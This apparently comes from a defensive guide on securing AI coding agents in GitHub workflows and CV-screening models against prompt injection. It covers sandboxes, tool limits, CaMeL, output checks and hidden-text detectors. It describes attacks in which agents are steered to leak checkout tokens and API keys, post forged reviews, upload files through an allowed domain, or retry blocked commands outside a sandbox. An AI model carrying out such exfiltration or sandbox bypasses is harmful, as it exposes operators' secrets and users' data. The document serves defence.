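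An attacker can do harm through a configuration file without manipulating the model. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47751* describes a flaw in how Claude Code Action handled `.mcp.json`, a file that lists MCP servers for the harness to use. The action read the contributor's copy and enabled every server in it, so an attacker could run code on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets. The attack required a privileged user or an automatic trigger to start the agent on the attacker's pull request. Since version 1.0.74, the action has restored `.mcp.json` and the `.claude/` folder from the base branch, the branch the pull request would merge into. The advisory doesn't list CLAUDE.md among the restored files, so the operator should test whether the action restores it too.

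Deleting every Markdown file from the checkout is a cruder solution. It removes CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md, but it also stops the agent from checking whether the documentation matches the code. It may miss other formats too. Gemini CLI loads custom commands from TOML files, and Claude's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues did not test these as attack routes, but they saw the number of such formats grow during their study. The next release of the harness can therefore make a list of forbidden files incomplete, which is a good reason to take the whole working folder from the protected branch.

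Filtering by path at the trigger does not work, because the workflow skips a pull request only if every file it changes is on the filter's list. An attacker can get past the filter by changing a source file as well as CLAUDE.md. Blocking every pull request that changes a configuration file prevents this, but it also stops outsiders from proposing legitimate improvements to those files.

None of this helps once a maintainer has merged a hostile configuration file, because the protected branch then contains it. Changes to these files need at least as much scrutiny as changes to the workflow.

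### Tools the task does not need

The operator should limit the agent to an explicit list of tools. Even commands that only display text can expose secrets. The Gemini workflow in GitInject allowed five shell commands, `cat`, `echo`, `grep`, `head` and `tail`, yet the attack through GEMINI.md recovered the API key. An agent that can read any file on the runner can also read the files where Linux exposes the settings of running programs.

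Tools that write are also a risk, because an agent that can edit an issue can publish a secret there. Daelman advises against letting agents write to issues or pull requests at all. But a reviewing agent has to deliver its review, so the operator can only narrow its permission, for instance to a single comment on the pull request that started the run.

Removing the shell stops the agent from running tests or searching the project with command-line programs. An attacker can still influence the agent's judgement as easily as before, because it can post a misleading review with only the ability to comment. If the agent can still write files, an attacker may also get it to leave a malicious one for a later step to run.

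### Hidden text and permission markers

Removing HTML comments before the model reads an issue is very effective against the attacks that people have posted. When Nakibly and Babo removed the comments from their 43 attacks, none of the five models carried out any of them. But most hidden text addressed to AI is harmless, and removing all of it would also delete the notes that projects use to coordinate their agents and configure their reviewers.

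They recommend filtering by author instead, removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping what the project's members and bots wrote. Templates complicate this, because hidden text from the project's own template appears to come from the outsider who opened the issue or pull request.

A filter that needs to keep template text can compare each hidden comment with the project's own templates, but it should accept only exact copies. The census used a looser rule, which also counted a comment as template text if it contained the original and was no more than twice as long. In a filter, that rule would let an attacker add a payload as long as the template text.

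The filter should also run every time the agent reads an issue, including an old one. On 10 November 2026, Nakibly and Babo checked the 43 attacks again and found 34 still online with their hidden text intact. Some were in issues that maintainers had closed, but closing an issue doesn't remove its text. This kind of filter doesn't catch a payload in a visible title, like the one Khan used against Cline.

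Outsiders can forge markers that grant permission, such as hidden comments that record an approval, so the software that reads a marker should verify that a trusted account posted it.

Nakibly and Babo prefer to grant permission through a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or the status of an automated check. Labels are suitable only if the operator controls who can set them, and an agent should never be able to set a label that grants it permission. GitHub's triage role lets people without write access manage labels, and issue-sorting agents often set them too. Three of the attacks in the census tried to make an agent in one of Microsoft's Azure projects change the labels on another pull request. If one of those labels had counted as approval, a successful attack would have made the agent approve the change.

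### What the settings stopped in GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these settings against nine attacks that arrive by pull request. Four steal a credential, four make a review miss a flaw, and one runs up the owner's bill. They also gave the agent five ordinary tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, spotting missing tests and noticing outdated documentation, to see how each setting affected its normal work. They ran every attack and task five times per setting.

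| Setting | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks completed | Which attacks remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | All |
| No checkout credential on disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 | Theft of the Gemini API key, four forged reviews, the bill |
| Restricted tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 | Four forged reviews, the bill |
| Markdown files removed | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 | One theft and one forged review through the description, the bill |
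| Trusted authors only | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 | None |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 | All |
| Low-cost combination | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 | One forged review through the description, the bill |
| Full combination | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 | None |

The low-cost combination consists of the first three settings after "no defence", and the full combination adds the author filter. The rows for the single settings show how the low-cost combination reduces nine attacks to two. Removing Markdown files stops all six attacks that use a configuration file (three thefts and three forged reviews). Keeping the checkout credential off the disk stops one of the other three, the theft through the description, which leaves one forged review and the bill.

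By this reasoning, those two settings alone would leave the same two attacks, and restricting the tools adds nothing against this set. The restriction is still worth adding as a backup, because it could keep the agent from reading an API key if a configuration file in a format other than Markdown got through. It also may not make the agent fail any more tasks. Restricting tools and removing Markdown each lost one task, and using both also lost only one, so both probably fail on the same task.

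The remaining forged review comes from an instruction in the pull request description. Only GPT-4o mini and the two Gemini Flash models obeyed this instruction in the earlier tests, so a stronger model would probably have ignored it, though perhaps not a better-written one. An attacker can run up the owner's bill with strong models too, but the workflow can limit the cost by checking the description's length before it calls the model. This check will also reject some large but legitimate pull requests.

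The author filter stops all nine attacks because they all come from outside the trusted list. A hostile file that a maintainer had already merged would get past it. The four tasks out of five also understate how much many projects would lose. A project that set up the agent to review strangers' pull requests could no longer use it for that. Adding the low-disruption settings to the filter stops no further attacks in this set and loses one more task, but they would still matter if someone took over a trusted account.

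With advisory-only permissions, the agent can comment but can't merge. All nine attacks still worked, because none of them depends on merging. A theft succeeds when the secret appears in the comment, and a forged review succeeds when the comment leaves out the flaw. Without merge rights for the agent, a person has to decide whether to merge the code. This helps only if that person checks the code independently, because the agent's review is just as misleading as before.

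The table shows which known attacks each setting covers. It can't show how often real attacks would succeed, since stopping seven of nine chosen attacks doesn't mean stopping 78% of those an operator will face. It also doesn't show how the settings hold up against an attacker who knows about them and adapts.

### What the vendors' defaults cover

GitHub and the three large AI vendors handle some of these steps by default. The details for OpenAI and Google come from Daelman's December 2025 report and the example workflows that Isbarov and colleagues tested in 2026.

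| Vendor | What the defaults protect | What they leave to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Secrets in `pull_request` runs from forks; the workflow file, the shared cache and the standard checkout in `pull_request_target` runs | Text that steers the agent; outside code that a workflow fetches by other means |
| Anthropic, Claude Code Action | Only users with write access can start it; bots cannot; `.mcp.json` and `.claude/` come from the base branch | A stranger's text in a run that a maintainer starts; the checkout credential in the example review workflow |
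| OpenAI, Codex Action | Only users with write access can start it; Codex runs without administrator rights | AGENTS.md in a checked-out contribution; the checkout credential in the example workflow |
| Google, Gemini CLI Action | The example starts on `pull_request`, leaves no checkout credential and allows five shell commands | GEMINI.md in a checked-out contribution; the API key in the main program's memory |

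GitInject's attack on GPT-4o mini through the pull request description worked with Codex's default sandbox, because reading the token from the disk requires no administrator rights. This suggests that Daelman was too optimistic in writing that Codex is vulnerable only if the operator both opens it to everyone and changes the setting that removes administrator rights. Protection therefore depends mostly on restricting who can start the agent, which doesn't help when a trusted user starts the agent on a stranger's pull request.

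Anthropic's separate Security Review action needs more caution because it isn't hardened against prompt injection, and the example workflow in its documentation checks out the contributor's version of the project.

Whether a project has the newer defaults also depends on how its workflow refers to each action. A workflow can name a floating version, such as `v4`, which receives updates automatically, or pin an exact version. GitHub added the checkout protection to the supported floating versions in July 2026, but TechRepublic notes that pinned workflows need a manual update and that version 1 will not get the protection. OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* reports that the `.mcp.json` fix likewise reached floating versions of Claude's action automatically, but not pinned ones. Pinning still protects a project if an attacker tampers with the action itself, which RyotaK showed was possible. Operators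 who pin their actions need to follow the vendors' security advisories and update promptly.

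## Sandboxing the agent and separating reading from acting

Workflow settings determine what a job can access when it starts. If malicious instructions still reach the model, the damage depends on what the agent's commands can do. A sandbox is an operating-system or network boundary that limits what those commands can read, change or contact, regardless of the model's output.

A model will usually obey a prompt that tells it not to open a credential file, but a sandbox blocks the attempt if it doesn't. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

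Sometimes nothing about an attack looks suspicious to the model. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey, Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound connections would have stopped the theft.

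### What each limit stops

A laptop and a runner need these limits for different reasons. A laptop holds the developer's keys and other projects, and a malicious change can stay there for months. GitHub discards a hosted runner after the job, so little on it can be damaged permanently. But the virtual machine mainly protects GitHub and its other customers, since the project's secrets are inside it with the agent.

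| Limit on | What it stops on a laptop | What it stops on a runner | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing files | Changes to startup scripts, other projects and the agent's settings | Changes to files outside the project that later steps use | Changes inside the project folder |
| Reading files | Theft of SSH keys and cloud credentials | Theft of credentials stored outside the project | Secrets inside the project folder |
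| Processes | Reading secrets from other running programs | Reading the API key from the harness | Whatever the command's own process holds |
| Environment variables | Theft of tokens set in the developer's terminal | Theft of secrets that the workflow passes in | Credentials in files |
| Outbound connections | Sending data to an attacker's server, downloading malware | The same | Sending data to an allowed site |

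GitInject shows how one missing limit can let an attacker steal a token. The sandbox and network limits blocked three simpler attacks that Isbarov and colleagues tried first. The fourth attack succeeded by reading the checkout token from the project folder, the one place the sandbox couldn't block because a coding agent has to be able to read it.

Without the process limit, which is easy to overlook, the commands in Guan's attack on Copilot could read other programs' environment variables. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux normally hides this information by giving each command a fresh view of running processes. It can't do this inside a container without special privileges, and Anthropic offers a weaker mode that reuses the container's existing view. An operator should turn on that mode only if the container already keeps the agent away from anything valuable.

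Some programs also accept requests from other programs on the same machine through local channels called Unix sockets. If a sandboxed command can reach the socket for Docker, the program that manages containers, it effectively controls the whole machine, because Docker will carry out its requests outside the sandbox.

Environment variables need a separate setting because, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands inherit the variables of the program that started them, including any credentials. An operator can remove named variables, or strip Anthropic's and the cloud providers' credentials from everything the harness starts.

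Removing a credential also breaks any command that needs it. Anthropic therefore added masking, which gives the command a placeholder instead. A proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays its network traffic, replaces the placeholder with the real credential in requests to approved sites. A hostile command can't copy the credential, but it can still use it while it runs. The operator should list the approved sites for each masked credential. Otherwise, the proxy supplies it to every site the sandbox allows.

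### Why limits on files and connections depend on each other

By default, Claude Code's sandbox restricts where commands can write files but lets them read almost the whole computer, including credential files. If the sandbox left the network open, a hostile command could read an SSH key and send it out in a single step.

In the opposite case, the sandbox blocks the network but lets commands write anywhere. A hostile command can't send anything yet, so it adds a line to a script that the developer's terminal runs at startup. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox with full network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) therefore treats both filesystem and network isolation as necessary.

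Even with both in place, the agent usually has to reach some sites. Code hosts and package registries allow uploads as well as downloads, so an attacker with an account on an allowed site may be able to receive data there. Guan's attack on Copilot used GitHub this way.

An outside researcher found the same weakness in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The machine could contact Anthropic's API because the product can't work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, and Anthropic's API was on its list of allowed destinations.

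Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token. The company now treats allowing a domain as allowing everything someone can do on it. For an operator, this means checking whether a stranger could collect data at each allowed site and, where the proxy supports it, allowing only the kind of request the agent needs.

By default, Claude Code's built-in proxy can read the name of the site a command requests but not the encrypted contents of the traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a route for stolen data, and that a command may be able to reach an unlisted site by naming a listed one. Operators who need stricter checks can replace the built-in proxy with one that decrypts and inspects the traffic. The replacement can then read everything the agent sends, and it takes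 over all the filtering.

### What the main coding agents include

The vendors' defaults differ, and the word "sandbox" covers quite different things. The entries for Codex describe OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026.

| Agent | Default state | Network by default | What still needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, on a laptop | Sandbox off | Once the sandbox is on, no sites allowed in advance | New sites, and retries outside the sandbox |
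| Codex, on a laptop | Sandbox on, writes limited to the project and temporary folders | Off | Network use and edits elsewhere |
| Codex, in the cloud | Container run by OpenAI | Off while the agent works | The operator enables access for each environment |
| Copilot's cloud agent | Temporary machine run by GitHub | Limited to a list of common development sites | Workflows triggered by its pull requests, and the merge |
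| Gemini CLI, on a laptop | Sandbox off | Open in the default macOS profile | Shell commands and file changes |

When the developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox, commands can write to the project and a temporary folder. In auto-allow mode, the harness runs most sandboxed commands without asking. The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's file-reading tool, its web tool and any connected MCP servers run outside it, so a sandbox rule against reading a file doesn't stop the file-reading tool. A deny rule in the permission settings applies to both that tool and sandboxed commands, so it is a safer way to protect a credential file.

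If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. Claude may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve the retry, but the mode that skips permission prompts allows it automatically, along with connections to unlisted sites. An operator who relies on the sandbox should set `failIfUnavailable` to true and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, and lock the list of sites with `strictAllowlist`. Commands the operator has excluded from the sandbox still run outside it.

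This sandbox isn't enough for unattended runs. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends putting the whole harness in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime, so that the file tools and MCP servers are inside the boundary too. Anthropic's example container includes a firewall that blocks every site not on an allowlist. A virtual machine isolates the agent most strongly but takes the most work to set up.

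**OpenAI Codex.** On a laptop, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project without asking, but the project's Git folder and Codex's own settings are read-only. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, turning on the network gives commands unrestricted access unless the operator also enables a separate proxy with a list of sites. Internally, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

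Codex in the cloud works in two phases. The setup phase has network access and the project's secrets, and installs the project's dependencies. The harness then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which is offline by default. This protects the secrets only if setup doesn't run an outsider's code, so an operator should not run installation scripts from an unreviewed pull request during setup.

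For unattended reviewers, OpenAI lists a combination of settings that lets Codex only read files and never ask for approval. This prevents hostile edits, but it doesn't stop an attacker from stealing something the agent can read, such as the checkout token. OpenAI also warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials. It advises running Codex this way only on trusted repositories, which rules out most strangers' pull requests.

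**GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.** GitHub gives Copilot's cloud agent a firewall with a list of permitted sites and lets it push only to its own branch. GitHub says the firewall covers commands that the agent starts through its shell, but not MCP servers or the operator's setup steps. Google's Gemini CLI can use a container or the sandbox built into macOS. The default macOS profile limits file writes but leaves the network open, which is the first of the two gaps described above.

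Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own internal use. Its 2026 article repeats the figure without saying that it came from internal use, and neither article explains how Anthropic counted the prompts. Staff at the company that makes the tool may also work differently from other developers. The figure does not directly measure attacks, but people pay less attention to each prompt when they see a great many, so removing the routine ones is useful in itself.

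Vendors also offer a second model that reviews requests in place of the user. Anthropic's version blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Those rates make it a reasonable addition to a sandbox but not a replacement for one, because an attacker may be able to steer the reviewing model as well.

### Flaws in the harness and its command filters

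A sandbox restricts only what happens after it starts, and the harness does some of its work before then. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project run code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. In the simplest case, the harness read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could name a command to run automatically. A developer who only wanted to look at a stranger's pull request could trigger that command by opening the folder in Claude Code. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the harness wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs anything from the project.

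Project settings could also weaken the sandbox itself. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a repository could re-enable the unsandboxed retry after the user had disabled it. The retry now stays off if the user has disabled it. Any settings file, including one in a repository, could also redirect sandboxed traffic to a different proxy port. The newer version ignores a repository's redirection if the user or administrator has locked the network settings.

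A more basic problem with command filters is that they assess a command by its text before it runs, and the same text can do different things depending on the settings and files around it. RyotaK found eight ways to run other programs without approval through commands that Claude Code treated as read-only. Anthropic responded by replacing a list of forbidden options with a list of permitted ones, which is a better filter but still relies on predicting what a command will do.

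Permission rules and sandboxing can also interfere with each other. In Claude Code, a rule that pre-approves a command also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox if it fails inside. An operator who pre-approves a harmless download tool to avoid prompts may therefore let it bypass the network limits. Disabling the retry outside the sandbox removes this risk.

Anthropic concluded from these incidents that the established components, such as the operating system's isolation features, worked, while the parts it had written itself failed. This is one company's experience, but it supports using a standard container or virtual machine rather than a home-made filter. However, the isolation provided by Cowork's virtual machine also prevented security teams' monitoring software from tracking what the agent did. Anthropic's current remedy is to let administrators retrieve logs afterwards.

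### One model reads, another part acts

A sandbox limits what a steered agent can do. Another approach keeps the part of the system that acts from reading the outsider's text. Willison proposed a version of this in 2023 that uses two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and a privileged model has tools but never reads the text.

The protection depends on what the reading model passes to the acting model. If the reading model returns a free-text summary, it can copy the payload into the summary, and the acting model will treat it as trusted text. Anthropic raises this concern about multi-agent systems, where text from a sub-agent may get more trust than the web page it came from.

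A fixed output format limits how much information the reading model can pass on. If it can only return one of five labels, and ordinary code rejects everything else, no sentence can get through. Each label carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. Even if someone had mistakenly put a 128-bit key in the reading model's prompt, an attacker would need at least 56 separate runs to extract it through the labels.

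### CaMeL

The most developed version of this two-model design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They noticed a gap in the basic design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both his address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, so nothing in them can make it choose a different action. But if an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document there.

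CaMeL handles the request in these steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the notes, extract an address and a file name, fetch the file, send it.
2. An interpreter, ordinary software that carries out the program line by line, runs it. The notes can't add or remove a step.
3. Where the program needs a value from free text, the quarantined model extracts it in a format the program specifies. It has no tools.
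4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, stating where it came from and who may see it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. The policy might allow a document to go only to people who already have access to it. If the address fails the check, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

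Software enforces the guarantee in steps 2 and 5, so it holds even if an attacker completely controls what the quarantined model returns. But it depends on the interpreter being correct and on someone writing policies for each tool.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Isbarov and colleagues describe as having 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases in four simulated environments. In the revised version of the CaMeL paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence, a difference of about seven tasks. The typical task used a little under three times as many tokens with CaMeL, which raised the running cost by about the same factor. Users may also have to answer more confirmation requests, which would bring back some of the prompts that a sandbox removes.

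The loss would probably be greater for open-ended coding. CaMeL writes its program before reading the untrusted data, but an agent fixing a bug often can't determine which file to open next until it has read the previous one. CaMeL is much better suited to tasks with a fixed procedure, such as sorting issues.

### Checked outputs in GitHub's agentic workflows

GitHub uses a simpler separation in its Agentic Workflows, which it released as a technical preview in February 2026. The operator describes the task in a Markdown file, and a tool converts it into an ordinary workflow with separate jobs. The job that runs the agent can read the project but can't change it. To add a label or post a comment, the agent writes a structured request, which GitHub calls a safe output.

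A later job with write permission checks the request against limits the operator set beforehand. The operator can allow only certain kinds of output, cap their number, and list the labels the agent may use. The job also removes links to sites outside an approved list, which closes one route for leaking data. Another step uses a model to look for signs of an attack before anything is published.

Checks in ordinary code are stronger than the model that looks for attacks. If the operator has permitted only one label from a list of five, no wording in an issue can get a label outside the list applied or a pull request merged. The model can miss attacks because it reads text an attacker may have shaped. Comments are harder to check than labels because they contain free text. If a secret reaches the agent's job, a comment could still leak it in disguised form.

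Unlike CaMeL, this design lets the agent read untrusted text and choose its next step. Its controls apply mainly at the point where a request becomes a change to the project, not to the agent's reasoning. This makes it much easier to use for work that nobody can plan in advance.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Operators also need a quick way to tell whether a deployment calls for such a design. Meta proposed one in October 2025 in *Agents Rule of Two*. Within one session, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

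- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, Meta wants human approval or some other reliable check on the agent's actions. Unlike Willison's trifecta, the rule also covers an agent that can merge code or delete records but can't send data out.

An agent that reviews strangers' pull requests reads untrusted input and communicates externally when it posts the review. It should therefore have no access to secrets or private repositories. An agent that works only on code from the project's own staff can have that access and also communicate externally.

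Willison objected that an agent with only the first and third properties can still do harm, since a payload can make it change something even if there is nothing private to steal. Counting the properties session by session can also miss an attack spread over several runs. Each run in RyotaK's two-run attack on Claude Code Action might have looked acceptable alone, so operators should count the properties across every run that reads what an earlier one wrote.

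### Issue triage as a worked example

A public project might want an agent to label new issues and link duplicates. The agent has to accept text from strangers, and its token and triggers should already be as narrow as the earlier settings allow. The project can then split the work as follows.

The reading job runs first and copies the issue's title and body into a prompt, along with a list of open issues. The model has no shell, file access or web search. It must return three values without explanation: a category (bug, feature, question, documentation or other), the number of a possible duplicate or "none", and whether a maintainer should look at the issue soon. The harness holds the API key and never puts it in the prompt.

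Ordinary code checks that the category is on the list and that the duplicate is a different, open issue in the same project. If any value is missing or invalid, the code discards the whole answer and flags the issue for a person to review. It doesn't ask the model to repair the answer in free text.

**Acting.** A second job adds one label to the issue. This job has permission to edit issues but never receives the stranger's text. If there is a duplicate, it also posts a fixed sentence with a link. It can't close the issue, start another agent or set a label that any other workflow treats as approval.

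Khan's payload against Cline was an instruction to install a package, and the reading model here has no tool for doing that. Neither job uses the shared cache, so an attacker can't use it to reach the release job, as they could at Cline. The attack on Gemini CLI's own project required the agent to write a token into an issue, but this model has no token and no field that could hold one.

The duplicate field carries much more information than the category. With 2,000 open issues to choose from, the two fields together can carry about 13 bits, so the 128-bit key from the earlier example could leak in 10 runs instead of 56. This doesn't matter while the model has no secrets to read. But if the project later added private security reports to the list of possible duplicates, an outsider could use the field to test what those reports contain. The list should therefore include only public issues.

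These restrictions make the agent less helpful. It can't write its own question to ask the reporter for a missing version number, reproduce the bug or explain why it chose a label. A project could give the model a few fixed questions to choose from, which the checking code would treat the same way as labels.

A code review agent is harder to confine this way, because a useful review needs free text about specific lines. The project can still keep reading and posting in separate jobs, limit the output to one comment on the pull request that started the run, and remove links. However, the model still determines the content of the comment about the code.

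### Forged verdicts remain possible

In GitInject's blinded review, Claude read the files it was supposed to read and posted a comment it was allowed to post, so no sandbox rule would have stopped it. The review would also have passed an output check, because its format was correct and only a warning was missing.

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in CaMeL. It doesn't protect against an attack that only changes what a piece of text says, such as one that produces a false summary of an email, if no data goes anywhere it shouldn't. The quarantined model has to interpret the untrusted text, and an attacker can influence that interpretation.

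These designs limit what a false verdict can directly cause. In the triage example, the worst immediate result is a wrong label, link or priority. But a stranger could still get a real vulnerability report labelled as a question and marked as not urgent. The label, link and priority would all be valid values, and the maintainers might leave the report unread for weeks.

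## Handling CVs before and while a model reads them

Nearly all the risk with a screening agent is that text in a CV will manipulate its verdict, which a sandbox can't prevent. The operator still controls which text reaches the model, how the prompt presents it and how much the outcome depends on the model's judgement. The steps below follow the order in which a CV passes through the system.

### Extract only what a person would see

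In *CrackedPDFs*, a benchmark of 29,322 synthetic PDFs, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out that a parser can discard the formatting (colour, position and drawing mode) that shows a sentence was invisible on the page. A check that runs after extraction can then judge only the wording.

The most direct remedy is to render each page as an image and read the text back with optical character recognition (OCR). Text that the page doesn't show then never reaches the model, however the applicant hid it. This also defeats a doctored font, which draws one character on the page while the file stores another. But OCR makes mistakes, especially with columns and tables, and a misread date could get an applicant wrongly rejected. The operator should also render at normal reading size, because at high magnification OCR may pick up tiny type that a recruiter would miss.

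Alternatively, the operator can keep the parser's text and use OCR only to check it. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes software that does this for each block of extracted text. It finds the smallest region of the page that contains the block, renders that region, runs OCR on it and compares the result with the extracted text. Any text that only the parser found is probably hidden. PhantomLint reports this text only if it also looks like a prompt. A CV screening system should report it either way, because hidden skills don't look like a prompt.

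The comparison also works on scanned CVs, which often contain an invisible text layer that repeats the words in the image. A rule against invisible text would delete that layer and leave no text to read, but the comparison would show that the layer matches the image.

The operator can delete hidden text from every CV without deciding whether the applicant meant to cheat. If the text was only left over from a template, the applicant loses nothing a recruiter would have seen. Mu and colleagues recommend keeping both the original file and the cleaned text so that someone can later check what the software removed.

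### Detect concealment instead of suspicious wording

Deleting hidden text protects the score, but an employer may also want to know which CVs contained it. Zhang and colleagues built two detectors that look for text a person can't see, and hireEZ now uses both in its products. In the study, both detectors used GPT-5 for the parts that need judgement.

The first detector works in two stages. In the first, ordinary code measures every piece of text in the PDF and flags any piece that matches at least one of four rules.

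| What the code measures | Limit | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Font size | Below about 4 points | Tiny type |
| Colour distance from the background | Below 15 | White text on a white page |
| Variation in brightness across the rendered text | Standard deviation below 3.0 | Text that blends in through colour or transparency |
| Share of the area that differs from the background | Below 1.5% | Text that the file contains but the page barely shows |

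The colour distance is √(ΔR² + ΔG² + ΔB²), where each Δ is the difference in red, green or blue on a scale from 0 to 255. Text in a grey 8 steps darker than white in all three would look like blank space to a recruiter on a white page. Its distance from white is √(3 × 8²), or about 13.9, so the rule catches it.

Only about 2% of CVs contain text that meets any of the rules. In the second stage, GPT-5 reads only the suspicious excerpts from those CVs and classifies each as a deliberate manipulation or an accident. The system flags a CV if GPT-5 classifies any of its excerpts as deliberate.

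The second detector gives the model images of all the pages and the full extracted text. The model looks for extracted text that doesn't appear in the images and judges whether someone hid it on purpose. Because this method has no fixed limits, it may catch new ways of hiding text, but the model sometimes reports visible text as missing, particularly in long documents.

The researchers compared the detectors on 62,029 CVs and checked flags by hand. Both detectors flagged the same 517 CVs, and all 100 checked from this group contained a real payload. The first detector alone flagged another 276, and 60 of the 100 checked contained one. The second alone flagged 85, of which 41 contained one. About 683 (517 + 0.6 × 276) of the first detector's 793 flags were correct, or 86.1%. The table extends this calculation to other ways of combining the two.

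| Flag a CV if | Flagged | Correct | Wrong | Known payloads missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first detector flags it | 793 | about 683 | about 110 | 41 |
| The second detector flags it | 602 | about 558 | about 44 | about 166 |
| Both flag it | 517 | about 517 | none in a sample of 100 | about 207 |
| Either flags it | 878 | about 724 | about 154 | none, by definition |

The first detector wrongly flags about one in 560 honest applicants. But payloads are rare, so about one in seven of its flags is wrong. Common causes of wrong flags are unusual headers, decorative text in the background colour and watermark fragments from conversion software. These come from the applicant's template or software, so every employer that uses the detector could wrongly flag the same person. Even a correct flag doesn't prove that the applicant knew about the payload.

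The detectors differ much more in speed and price than in accuracy. The first takes 1.35 seconds and costs $0.0001 per CV, while the second takes 24.82 seconds and costs $0.0134. For 200,000 CVs, that is about 75 hours and $20 compared with 1,380 hours and $2,680. A small employer with 300 applicants could easily afford both, paying about 3 cents for the first and $4 for the second.

A large platform could run the first detector on every CV and the second only on those the first flags. For the 793 flagged CVs in the study, running the second detector would add about $11. Its results should only set the order in which a person reviews the flagged CVs. If it were allowed to clear CVs without review, it would clear about 166 that contain real payloads.

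The second detector also failed to finish on many long CVs, typically those of more than 20 pages. This is the main reason the comparison covers only about three quarters of the 83,277 CVs in the set. An applicant could add pages to make the check time out, so the operator should never count an unfinished check as a pass. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing one page at a time, which shortens each request.

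Both detectors use a language model to read the applicant's hidden text, which could include an instruction to label that text harmless. This is another reason to delete hidden text from every CV, whatever the detector's result.

### Why general-purpose detectors do badly on CVs

Several detectors search extracted text for signs of prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which contained a hidden payload. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

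| Detector | Payloads found, of 100 | Honest CVs flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 |
| DataSentinel | 87 | more than 9,000 |

PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for commands, but most hidden text in CVs contains none. If the 100 payloads were typical, only about ten were commands, so these two detectors may have found much of what they were designed to find. DataSentinel flagged nearly every CV. Only 0.9% of the CVs it flagged were manipulated, compared with 1% of all the CVs, so it was slightly more likely to flag an honest CV than a manipulated one.

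This test can't show how much better the hireEZ detectors are, because the researchers drew the 100 manipulated CVs from those that both of their own detectors had flagged, and the honest ones from those that both had passed. Their detectors would therefore be right every time on this set. The set also leaves out payloads that only one of the two caught, which were presumably harder to find. The result for hidden skills is still convincing, because a concealed skill can't be told from a real one by its wording.

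Thienpreecha and Subramanian found that general detectors can miss hidden commands too. PromptGuard caught 25% of the commands in their PDFs when it read the extracted text. A detector that also examined the PDF's structure caught 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. The published accuracy figures imply that all 78 were among the 973 decoys, which were harmless variants of the documents that contained the attacks. The test files were all one-page synthetic PDFs from a single generator, whereas real CVs come from many templates and may resemble the decoys more than the other harmless files. The detector also did no better than chance at ranking files with acrostics, which spell out a message in scattered letters, above their harmless decoys.

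A text detector can be good at finding injected commands if its developers train it on CVs. *RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026) describes a detector from the job site Indeed that uses a small model to read every CV and a larger one to check those the first flags. In a test on 1,945 real CVs, 168 of which contained injected commands, the best version found 165 of the 168 and wrongly flagged three others. It takes about a tenth of a second per CV and costs about $14 per million. A list of 35 forbidden phrases found only 37% of the same commands.

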